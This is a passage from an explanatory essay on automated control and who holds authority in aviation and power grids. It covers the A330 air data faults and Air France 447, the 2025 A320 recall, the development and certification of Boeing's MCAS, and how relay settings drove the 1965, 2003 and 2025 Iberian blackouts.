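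Airbus had introduced the flaw while correcting another. Flight tests before certification revealed a problem with the original filter, and the reviews and tests of its replacement in 1991 and 1992 missed the new flaw. Almost 20 years later, the ATSB found it hard to establish why, because little information had survived. A more recent clue came in September 2006, when the same air data unit, on the same aircraft, produced a stream of false warnings for half an hour without affecting the flight controls. Maintenance staff tested the unit by the manufacturer's procedures, found no fault and returned the aircraft to service.

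The ATSB calculated that one such dive in 28 million flight hours met the certification standard for a hazardous failure, which allows at most one in 10 million hours, but Airbus still redesigned the filter. A single event is weak evidence for a rate. If such dives occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in 28 million hours is about 0.03 to 5.6. The upper end is one dive every 5 million hours, twice the permitted rate.

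Soft limits did not remove the danger of false data. In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up steeply because its air data unit was using a failed sensor, and it climbed until the stall warning went off. The crew could act at once, disconnecting the autopilot and recovering by hand, whereas the Qantas captain had to wait for the computers to stop. Airbus gave A330 crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit, and when the Qantas fault recurred on another of the airline's A330s in December 2008, the pilots shut down the unit's air data in 28 seconds.

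### Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447, another A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The three airspeed readings stopped agreeing. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system responded as designed by discarding the air data, disconnecting the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switching to a control law with fewer protections. The captain was on his rest break, leaving two co-pilots at the controls.

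The French accident investigation bureau, BEA, divided the recording at two moments, the autopilot's disconnection and, about 46 seconds later, the start of the continuous stall warning. Within ten seconds of the disconnection, the pilot flying had raised the nose to 11° while moving the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. After 11 seconds his colleague called out that they had lost the speeds. The aircraft slowed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet, then stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft was still falling, with its nose above the horizon, when it hit the sea 263 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

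The engines and control surfaces were working normally. If the crew had kept the same pitch and thrust, the aircraft would have flown on much as before, and the airspeed readings were valid again after about a minute. An alarm alerted the crew to the disconnection immediately, but they had much more trouble understanding the situation. The stall warning added to their confusion. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The two sidesticks were not linked, so the other pilot could not feel that he was pulling back.

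In normal law that pull would have taken the aircraft to its angle-of-attack limit and no further. The computers withdrew this protection just as they returned control to a pilot who had probably never had to fly without it at that altitude. He may still have expected it to work, but we can't tell from the recording. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither co-pilot had training in flying the jet by hand at high altitude, and that neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The pilot flying had 2,936 total flight hours. His stall exercises dated from 2004, when he qualified on the A320, because his later A330 course taught only the differences between the two types. Experiments have since measured how much pilots' manual skills decline when they use automation.

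The BEA attributed the Air France 447 accident to both the probes and the pilots. *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (AINonline, 2012) lists the inconsistent airspeeds and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the causes. Other A330 crews had come through similar failures, and no passenger had died in an A330 accident before that night. The handover from autopilot to pilots was therefore survivable, but the success of other crews was weak assurance that these two pilots would manage it at night with no warning.

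### The recall of 2025

The A320's computers themselves caused a problem on 30 October 2025, on a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* gives preliminary data from the American authorities, who thought the nose had dropped for four or five seconds during a switch from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

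On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that it had analysed a recent event and found that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". It asked airlines to take immediate precautionary action on a "significant number" of aircraft. Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) cited industry sources who put that number at about 6,000, more than half the global A320-family fleet. The European regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, allowing only short trips without passengers to reach a workshop. The FAA issued a matching order, later published as *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). For most aircraft, the fix was an earlier version of the software. Within days Airbus said the work was nearly complete.

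EASA was more cautious than Airbus about the cause. Its current order, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The worst case it describes is an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

The ATSB had also considered radiation in the Qantas investigation. It found too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip in the air data unit, but it listed such strikes as a continuing risk to airborne equipment. The A320 had been flying for 37 years at the time of the recall, but the affected software was a recent version. A regulator may grant authority to a type of aircraft once, but the software that exercises that authority keeps changing, and each version needs its own review. In this case the checks before release missed something,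 and the order came a month after the dive.

### What accident rates can show

Airbus publishes an annual comparison of accidents that sorts jets into four generations. The first includes the Boeing 707 and the second the 727. The third, which includes the 757, has flight management computers and cockpit screens. The fourth, which includes the A320 and the 777, has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. In these figures, each generation has had a lower rate of fatal accidents per flight than the one before. The drop is particularly large for loss of control in flight, which envelope protection exists to prevent. In Airbus's reports from the late 2010s, the fourth generation's rate of these accidents was roughly three-quarters below the third's.

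That drop is the best statistical evidence that protection saves lives, because general improvements such as better weather forecasts should reduce many kinds of accident, while envelope protection should mostly reduce this one. But newer aircraft also have better engines and newer parts, and airlines that can afford them often have more to spend on training. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison. The counts are small, so if the true rate were one loss of control in 100 million flights, a single additional crash could double the recorded rate.

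The generations are also too broad to settle the argument between Airbus and Boeing, because the same group includes aircraft with hard limits and aircraft with soft limits. The totals don't separate accidents in which protection failed from those in which it was switched off. Flight 447 counts as a fourth-generation loss of control, although the crew stalled the aircraft after the computers had disabled the stall protection. Automation can contribute to accidents in the older generations too, as Boeing's MCAS software did in two crashes of the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design.

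## Boeing's MCAS

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, is flight-control software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to correct how the control column felt in a few unusual manoeuvres. It began as a small adjustment at high speed. By the time airlines were flying the plane, one faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest public account of how the system grew. Its tone is openly hostile to Boeing, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own e-mails and design documents.

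### Why the aircraft needed it

In 2011 Airbus was offering airlines a more fuel-efficient A320. Boeing decided it had no time to design a new aircraft and instead fitted new engines to the 737, creating the 737 MAX. The 737 sits low because it was designed in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags by hand. On the previous version, the 737 NG, the engines hung 17 inches above the ground, compared with at least 29 inches on the 757. The MAX's engines were larger than the NG's, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up.

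This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack. Regulations require the control column to resist with a certain force as the pilot pulls back towards a stall, and on the MAX it became too light. According to the FAA (2020), this happened only in small parts of flight that airliners do not normally enter, such as near a stall or in hard turns. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

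MCAS acts on the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots tilt the whole stabiliser to trim the aircraft, or balance it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the control column. The column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the stabiliser's rear edge. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS responded to a high angle of attack by tilting the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder to keep the nose at the same angle, which restored the heavier feel.

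Unlike the A320's envelope protection, MCAS did not limit how far the pilot could pull the nose up, though people often call it an anti-stall system. Its purpose was modest, but it worked by moving the stabiliser, a powerful control surface. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, the elevators can no longer counteract it, and the nose stays down however hard the pilot pulls.

### Ten seconds in the simulator

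Boeing assumed that a false activation would look to pilots like a runaway stabiliser, a familiar emergency in which the trim motor keeps running. Pilots respond by turning the motor off with cutout switches between the seats. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise a runaway and deal with it within four seconds.

On 1 November 2012 a Boeing engineer e-mailed colleagues about simulator runs of a false MCAS activation during a tight turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic", because by then the aircraft was going too fast to recover. The engineer asked whether Boeing should rate a false activation as hazardous or catastrophic, assuming some pilots would be too slow.

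A catastrophic rating would have mattered because FAA guidance holds that the failure of one component should never cause a catastrophe. Boeing kept the lower rating, counting on "pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork". Two pilots were far too few to show how often airline crews would be slow, but enough to show that Boeing could not rely on crews to respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It told the committee that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA, and the two most senior managers of the MAX programme said they had not known of the result.

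### An addition to Speed Trim

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. One of the company's main goals was to let pilots qualified on the 737 NG move to the MAX after Level B training, which uses a computer but no simulator. On 4 May 2013 Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, sent senior colleagues a list of risks that included, under pilot training, an autopilot change that MCAS had made necessary.

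Later that month a group of employees discussed dropping the name MCAS. Someone complained in Boeing's tracking database that every new buzzword cost money through changes to manuals and training. The minutes, which an employee e-mailed on 7 June, recorded a concern that emphasising the function as new could have a "greater certification and training impact". The group chose to keep the name inside the company and to describe MCAS externally as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function that moves the stabiliser when the aircraft's speed drifts from the one the pilot has trimmed for. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA approved the plan.

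The description was technically correct, because MCAS is part of the Speed Trim software, but it left out that no airliner had used its stabiliser to change the feel of the control column before. No senior leader attended the meeting. Boeing applied the same reasoning to the cockpit. A design memo of November 2012 showed a warning light for MCAS failures, but Boeing later deleted the light on the ground that the Speed Trim light covered them.

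### The changes of 2016

The first version of MCAS activated only when the angle of attack and the load factor (the g-force of a hard turn) were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at low speed too. Because control surfaces have less effect in slower air, the redesign raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees.

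The version of MCAS that entered service no longer required high g-force, because a slow approach to a stall involves little of it. A high angle of attack alone could trigger the system. This removed a safeguard that may have looked incidental. A broken sensor can report a false angle, but it cannot put the aircraft into a hard turn. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between them from flight to flight. On 17 December 2015, more than three months before the redesign, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work for the FAA had asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS.

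The leaders approved the redesign at a meeting that began at 8:00 a.m. At 11:16 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, e-mailed an FAA official asking to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That described the first version much better than the redesigned one, which could act at speeds an airliner reaches soon after take-off. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

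In June a test pilot flying at low speed found that MCAS kept countering his attempts to trim. When an engineer asked what would happen with a faulty sensor, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that a pilot could fight the system and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider this a safety issue. Attendees at a meeting on 22 June concluded that Boeing did not need to redesign MCAS for sensor faults.

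### Why the limit did not hold

On paper MCAS had an authority limit. One activation could move the stabiliser by no more than 2.5 degrees, which at 0.27 degrees per second took

$$\frac{2.5}{0.27} \approx 9.3 \text{ seconds}$$

But the limit applied to each activation separately, and a pilot could set off the next one by trying to correct the last. If the sensor still showed a high angle, any use of the electric trim switches, however brief, reset the function. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS issued a new command, which moved the stabiliser by the full amount from wherever it then stood. If the pilot takes back $p_i$ degrees after activation $i$, the stabiliser's distance from its starting point after $n$ full activations is

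$$D_n = 2.5\,n - \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The software did not cap $D_n$. A pilot who reversed 2.25 degrees after each activation would correct 90% of the error, but after ten activations the stabiliser would still be 2.5 degrees out, the same as after one uncorrected activation. A pilot who only tapped the switch, reversing half a degree each time, would leave it 4 degrees out after two activations. Under the first design, the same two taps would have left it 0.2 degrees out.

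MCAS would have issued only one command during a false reading if the pilot never touched the trim switches, but using them allowed it to activate again. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a heavy column by trimming at once. The company's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one, which is true only if the pilot reverses the full 2.5 degrees of nose-down trim each time. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that two activations without any counteraction made the column too heavy to move.

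### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. A workshop had miscalibrated the angle-of-attack sensor during an earlier repair. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. Twenty full activations at low speed would move the stabilizer a total of 50 degrees, so the pilots must have undone or interrupted most of them before they lost control.

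On the aircraft's previous flight, the crew had faced the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could handle the failure. One flight is weak evidence for that, especially as a third pilot in the cockpit had helped. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, compared this flight with the two fatal ones and found that none of the three crews had reacted as Boeing assumed. Besides activating MCAS, the false sensor reading set off a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude displays. Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all of these at once, so it underestimated how long they would need to understand the fault.

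Boeing's bulletin of 6 November and the FAA's emergency order of 7 November told crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure but did not mention MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines on 10 November. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had activated four times. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after every other aviation authority had done so. (The House committee's timeline misprints the year as 2020.)

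### Who checked the design

The FAA can delegate certification work to a manufacturer, whose authorised employees then decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept the approval of the stabiliser's safety analysis, which covered MCAS, but in December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version and delegated that approval too. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of a second analysis that covered MCAS, asked for corrections and left the final approval to Boeing. It certified the aircraft that March.

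After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine this process. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Most authorities use delegation, and the team wrote that its extent "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays involved. In this case, the team found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA office overseeing Boeing lacked staff, and some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the project. The team also learned of signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the engineers who acted for the FAA.

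The central finding of the Joint Authorities Technical Review was that nobody had evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents that Boeing submitted. Information about MCAS was scattered across many documents, and Boeing did not consistently update the safety assessments as the design changed. The rules for modified aircraft made the gap easier to miss because they cover each change and the areas it affects. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors but did not affect them, so the sensors, which Boeing had carried over from the 737 NG, fell outside the certification review. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators also examine the areas that affect a change.

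Even within Boeing, Teal, who approved the design, told the committee that he did not know at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The FAA's draft review after the first crash found gaps in Boeing's information but no breach of the rules. If that is right, the rules allowed a manufacturer to increase a system's power more than fourfold without anyone having to assess the result as a whole.

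### Did Boeing hide it?

In September 2020, Boeing's lawyers told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in a letter that the company had not hidden MCAS. They wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system by name over many years, and had explicitly called it new. Boeing also said that it had reported the system's extension to low speeds many times and that FAA staff had watched the extended function during flight tests.

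The record supports part of this. The committee accepts that Boeing told the FAA about MCAS, sometimes as a new function, and that some of its communications gave the wider speed range. But telling a regulator that a function exists does not tell it how much power the function has. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a change to Speed Trim that would act only in limited conditions, and that the FAA therefore gave it no special attention. Boeing did not update the certification plans for the low-speed extension, and the official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual had never heard of the extension. The ten-second result apparently never reached the FAA.

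The claim about customers is weaker. Boeing described MCAS to Southwest Airlines in training slides in July 2014, but the slides predated the redesign and the information did not reach Southwest's pilots. Most MAX pilots learned that MCAS existed after the Lion Air crash. Boeing explained that it wanted manuals to contain only what pilots needed, which is a reasonable aim in general. However, the 2013 minutes mention cost and training but not overloading pilots. The committee found it difficult to say whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had judged badly.

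### The redesign

Boeing had already built a more restrained MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker based on its 767. The version that the FAA approved for the MAX in November 2020 has several of the same limits.

| | KC-46 tanker | MAX as first certified | MAX after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One | Two |
| Activations | One | Another after each use of the trim switches | One per high-angle event |
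| Total movement | Limited | No overall limit | Stops while the elevators can still control the aircraft |

If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees, the computers now keep MCAS from acting. They cannot determine which of the two is wrong, so the pilots may lose the function for the rest of the flight. This is safer than letting MCAS act on a wrong reading, which was far more dangerous than not having it. Without MCAS, the column feels too light only in manoeuvres that airliners hardly ever make. MCAS can activate again only after the angle of attack has fallen back below the threshold, and the pilot's trim switches no longer reset it.

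Boeing also made the two flight control computers monitor each other's trim commands, after a review found a very unlikely computer fault that would still have required a quick response from the crew. The FAA dropped the four-second assumption and set a new test for the whole system, that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the pilots act. The agency itself made all the compliance decisions on the redesign, and it required US airline pilots to complete special training, including simulator sessions, before flying the MAX again.

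### Congress and the courts

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can, without a command from the crew, operate functions needed to control an aircraft. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Forkner, the only person prosecutors charged, in March 2022. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the department's request, after the company had agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. The judge wrote that he did not think the dismissal served the public interest but he lacked the authority to refuse it.

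The FAA still delegates work to Boeing. In 2019 it stopped the company from issuing the final safety certificates for individual new MAX aircraft, but in September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

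## Automatic protection and control in power grids

Unlike a 737 MAX, which can fly safely without MCAS, a power grid cannot run without automation, because power stations must generate electricity at almost the same moment as customers use it. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its standard 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe. If supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Large deviations can damage steam turbines, so power stations disconnect automatically to protect them, but during a shortage each disconnection reduces supply further.

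Faults leave operators even less time. When a line touches a tree or lightning strikes it, a very large current flows through the short circuit and the voltage nearby collapses. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), automatic equipment can disconnect a faulty line in less than a tenth of a second, and a stable grid recovers within about three seconds. No operator could notice, understand and correct a fault that fast. Operators instead prepare the grid to survive the sudden loss of any one line or generator.

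### Four layers of automation

Protective relays came first, early in the twentieth century. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line, and if the readings indicate a fault, it signals a circuit breaker, a heavy-duty switch, to disconnect, or "trip", the line. Each relay acts without human approval and controls only one piece of equipment, but its action affects other parts of the grid. The power that the line was carrying shifts at once to other lines and may overload them.

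From about the 1930s, utilities added automatic generation control, which adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds. The software calculates an area control error:

$$\text{ACE} = \Delta P + \beta\,\Delta f$$

Here $\Delta P$ is the power that an area exports above its schedule, $\Delta f$ is how far the frequency is above its standard value, and $\beta$ is the area's share of responsibility for correcting frequency. If an area with a $\beta$ of 500 megawatts (MW) per hertz imports 100 MW more than planned while the frequency is 0.02 hertz low, the error is −100 − 10 = −110 MW, so the software raises generation by 110 MW. This layer has wide authority, but a grid can often do without it for a while. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost it twice on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, for about a quarter of an hour each time, and the task force found no sign that the losses mattered.

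Some plants also follow emergency rules that engineers set in advance. When the St. Lawrence hydroelectric plant in New York State lost two main lines in 1965, five of its 16 generators disconnected automatically. The Federal Power Commission (1965), the US regulator that investigated that year's blackout, thought that keeping all 16 running would probably have cut off power to everyone nearby. With the remaining 11, the plant kept supplying local factories and an air base.

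Automatic load shedding is the last resort. When the frequency falls to a set level, such as 59.3 hertz, relays at substations cut off blocks of customers so that supply can meet the remaining demand. Most North American utilities adopted it only after 1965.

### How a relay recognises a fault

The most common relay on transmission lines is the distance relay, also called an impedance relay. It divides voltage by current to get the line's apparent impedance, which is roughly how strongly the circuit resists the current:

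$$Z = \frac{V}{\sqrt{3}\,I}$$

$V$ is the voltage between two of the line's three conductors, and the $\sqrt{3}$ converts it to the voltage of a single conductor. A 345,000-volt (345 kV) line carrying 1,000 amperes has an apparent impedance of about 199 ohms. If a short circuit pulls the voltage at the relay down to 100 kV and drives the current up to 6,000 amperes, the apparent impedance falls to about 9.6 ohms. The relay trips when the impedance drops below its setting. Impedance also gives the location of the fault, since a line has a fairly constant impedance per mile. At 0.6 ohms per mile, an impedance of 9.6 ohms means the fault is 16 miles away.

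Each relay has three zones. Zone 1 covers about 80% of the line and trips with no delay. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and waits a moment, so that relays nearer the fault can act first. Zone 3 reaches much further and waits one or two seconds, as a backup in case equipment on a neighbouring line fails. A longer reach needs a higher impedance setting. Heavy load on a healthy line also lowers the impedance the relay measures, so the further a relay reaches, the more easily it can trip on an overload when there is no fault.

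### A forgotten setting

In 1956 a circuit breaker failed to open during a fault at the Sir Adam Beck hydroelectric plant, on the Canadian side of Niagara Falls, and Ontario lost the plant's whole output. Ontario Hydro, the provincial utility, reviewed its backup protection and in January 1963 changed the backup relays on the five lines carrying power north from the plant towards Toronto. To detect faults beyond the next switching station, the relays had to trip at a flow well below what the lines could carry. Ontario Hydro set them at about 375 MW, much more than the lines were carrying at the time.

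Power flows grew over the next 34 months as breakdowns at a new steam plant forced Ontario to import more power from the United States and winter demand rose. The relay setting did not change, and the system's operators did not know what it was. By the afternoon of 9 November 1965, one line was carrying an average of 356 MW. At 5:16 p.m., an ordinary fluctuation raised its load to the relay's setting, and the relay disconnected the line. The load shifted to the other four lines, which all tripped within about 2.5 seconds.

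The relay gained authority without any change to its design. In 1963 it could disconnect its line only if there was a fault. By 1965 it could also disconnect a working line on an evening of heavy demand. All five lines had similar relays and carried similar loads, so one trip was enough to set off the rest.

About 1,500 MW that had been serving customers around Toronto reversed direction and surged into New York State, where the main transmission lines separated within seconds. New York City's lights stayed on for roughly 12 more minutes while the frequency sank. The operator on duty at Consolidated Edison, the city's utility, had full authority to cut off some customers or disconnect from neighbouring utilities. But he had no instructions on how low the frequency should fall before he did either, and the industry's general guidance was to stay connected if at all possible. His control was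 therefore close to nominal, even though he had minutes to act, and he made no clear decision in time. The commission thought that cutting off part of the city early might have saved the rest. The blackout affected about 30 million people.

Investigators did not find the relay until 15 November, because no equipment had failed or been damaged. The commission recommended frequent checks of relay settings, but it had no specific responsibility for grid reliability and had never approved how the utilities operated. It left open whether utilities should rely on automatic load shedding or on better-informed operators. In a statement reproduced by The American Presidency Project, President Lyndon Johnson called for work to continue until widespread failures were "not only improbable but impossible". In 1968 the utilities founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation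 (NERC), which wrote voluntary rules.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003. The computers kept collecting accurate data about the grid, but operators no longer got audible or written alerts when something changed. FirstEnergy had not installed anything to warn them that the alarm software had failed. At 2:41 the main server failed, and the alarm program transferred to the backup server, still stalled. The backup server failed 13 minutes later.

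These failures sent automatic pages to the company's technicians. They restarted the main server at 3:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working, and the alarms were still down. Starting at 3:05, three of FirstEnergy's 345 kV lines touched trees and tripped, though none was carrying more than its rated load. Staff at neighbouring organisations telephoned to ask about the losses, but the operators discounted these calls because their own out-of-date screens showed nothing wrong. When the operators learned of the alarm failure, at about 3:42, they decided against a full restart, which would have left them with even less information while the grid was precarious.

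Each lost line pushed more power onto the others, including Sammis-Star, a 345 kV line into northern Ohio. FirstEnergy rated it at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a measure of total power flow. The neighbouring utility and two regional coordinators were using a limit of 950 MVA in normal conditions and 1,076 in an emergency. The task force could not determine when or why the ratings had diverged. The formula for $Z$ shows what a load of that size does to the relay's measurement. Because a given power flow $S$ needs more current as the voltage falls, the apparent impedance works out as

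$$Z = \frac{V^2}{S}$$

and a 10% fall in voltage reduces it by 19%. The table applies this to the line's ratings, with illustrative voltages.

| Load on the line | Voltage | Current | Apparent impedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 MVA | 345 kV | 1,590 A | 125 Ω |
| 1,310 MVA | 345 kV | 2,192 A | 91 Ω |
| 1,310 MVA | 310.5 kV | 2,436 A | 74 Ω |

A zone 3 relay set at, say, 80 ohms would leave the line connected in the first two cases and trip it in the third, although FirstEnergy would have considered the load acceptable. Real relays also respond to the angle between voltage and current. Current lags far behind voltage during a short circuit, and it lags to a lesser extent when much of the flow is reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing work. On Sammis-Star the reactive flow was almost ten times higher than earlier in the day.

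At 4:05:57 p.m. a zone 3 relay tripped the line, although the line had no fault. The load was above the line's emergency rating and the voltage was low. The task force concluded that the relay had operated as designed. In the next five minutes, another 13 important lines tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays that utilities had set to reach as far as zone 3 relays. By 4:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

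### Would the grid be safer without them?

According to the task force, if those relays had not tripped, the overloaded lines would have heated up and sagged until they touched something, perhaps after 20 to 30 minutes. One smaller Ohio line had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal rating. In that time operators might have recognised the problem and cut off some customers. This is probably optimistic about FirstEnergy's own operators, who had already missed an hour of warnings, though others were watching by then. Automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage looks like a better remedy. The task force's modelling suggested that it might have contained the overloads by about 4:09, but northeast Ohio had no such system.

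The argument against long-reaching backup relays does not apply to relays in general. In April 1965, tornadoes in Indiana and Ohio knocked out 28 of one company's high-voltage lines, and nobody outside the storm area lost power. The Federal Power Commission noted that relays clear many short circuits during storms while the rest of the system stays in service. During the 2003 blackout, automatic trips protected generators from severe damage and separated stable areas from the collapsing one. Most of New England kept its power because it had enough generation and shed load quickly. No one investigates the blackouts that relays prevent, so a history of famous failures makes relays look worse than they are.

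No person could react fast enough to do a relay's work on a short circuit. The case for automating zone 3 is weaker, because it waits a second or more and guards against a rarer event, the failure of other equipment. By 2003 many North American regions had already stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kV and above. The task force found that utilities had not coordinated their settings to make a cascade less likely, and had never meant to. It did not blame any single relay. Each setting protected one line or generator, much as each of Boeing's documents had covered only part of MCAS.

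NERC's own investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, found that utilities had repeated failings that earlier inquiries had identified, including poor tree trimming and inadequate operator training. The task force's first recommendation was to make reliability rules compulsory, with substantial penalties. Congress did so in 2005. A later NERC standard also deals with the Sammis-Star problem directly. In general, a line's relays must not trip at 150% of its rated current, even with the voltage down to 85%. Applied to FirstEnergy's rating, that means a relay has to leave the line connected until the apparent impedance falls to

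$$\frac{0.85 \times 345{,}000}{\sqrt{3} \times 1.5 \times 2{,}192} \approx 51 \text{ ohms}$$

The 80-ohm relay in the example would break the rule.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Relays also drove the blackout of 28 April 2025 in continental Spain and Portugal, but this time the voltage was too high. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. The following sequence comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), except for the last line, which comes from WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*.

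| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants in Granada disconnect, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Solar and wind plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
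| 12:33:30 | Voltage reaches zero |

Voltage depends largely on reactive power. Long lines that carry little load produce it, which raises the voltage, while generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it. When a plant that was absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises, and relays may then disconnect other plants to protect them from overvoltage. This loop blacked out two countries in 33 seconds. Automatic load shedding worked as planned but could not stop it, because shedding load is a remedy for too little generation. Cutting off customers also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further.

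For half an hour before the collapse, operators had been dealing with power oscillations across the grid. They damped these by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but according to Power Magazine both steps raised voltages. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. Spanish operators switch these reactors by hand, and they had no time to connect the rest.

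Most of Spain's renewable plants could not help control the voltage, because they kept a fixed ratio between real and reactive power whatever the voltage was. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power at full output absorbs only 10 at half output, so a quick cut in generation pushes the voltage up. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, noted that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. The grid operator planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and they faced no financial penalty.

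Relays disconnected plants in an instant while people were still switching the equipment that might have kept the voltage down. The German news site heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* concluded that a lack of automation had contributed, and the evidence supports this. Spain had automated the disconnection of plants far more fully than the voltage control that would have let them stay connected.

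### Disputes over blame

Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid, reported in June that load shedding on its own network had worked correctly. It called for a review of overvoltage settings on the lines that connect power plants to the grid, to prevent further "incorrect disconnections". If plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, their owners bear much of the responsibility. If the voltage had already passed the permitted limit, the relays operated correctly and the question is why nobody had controlled the voltage.

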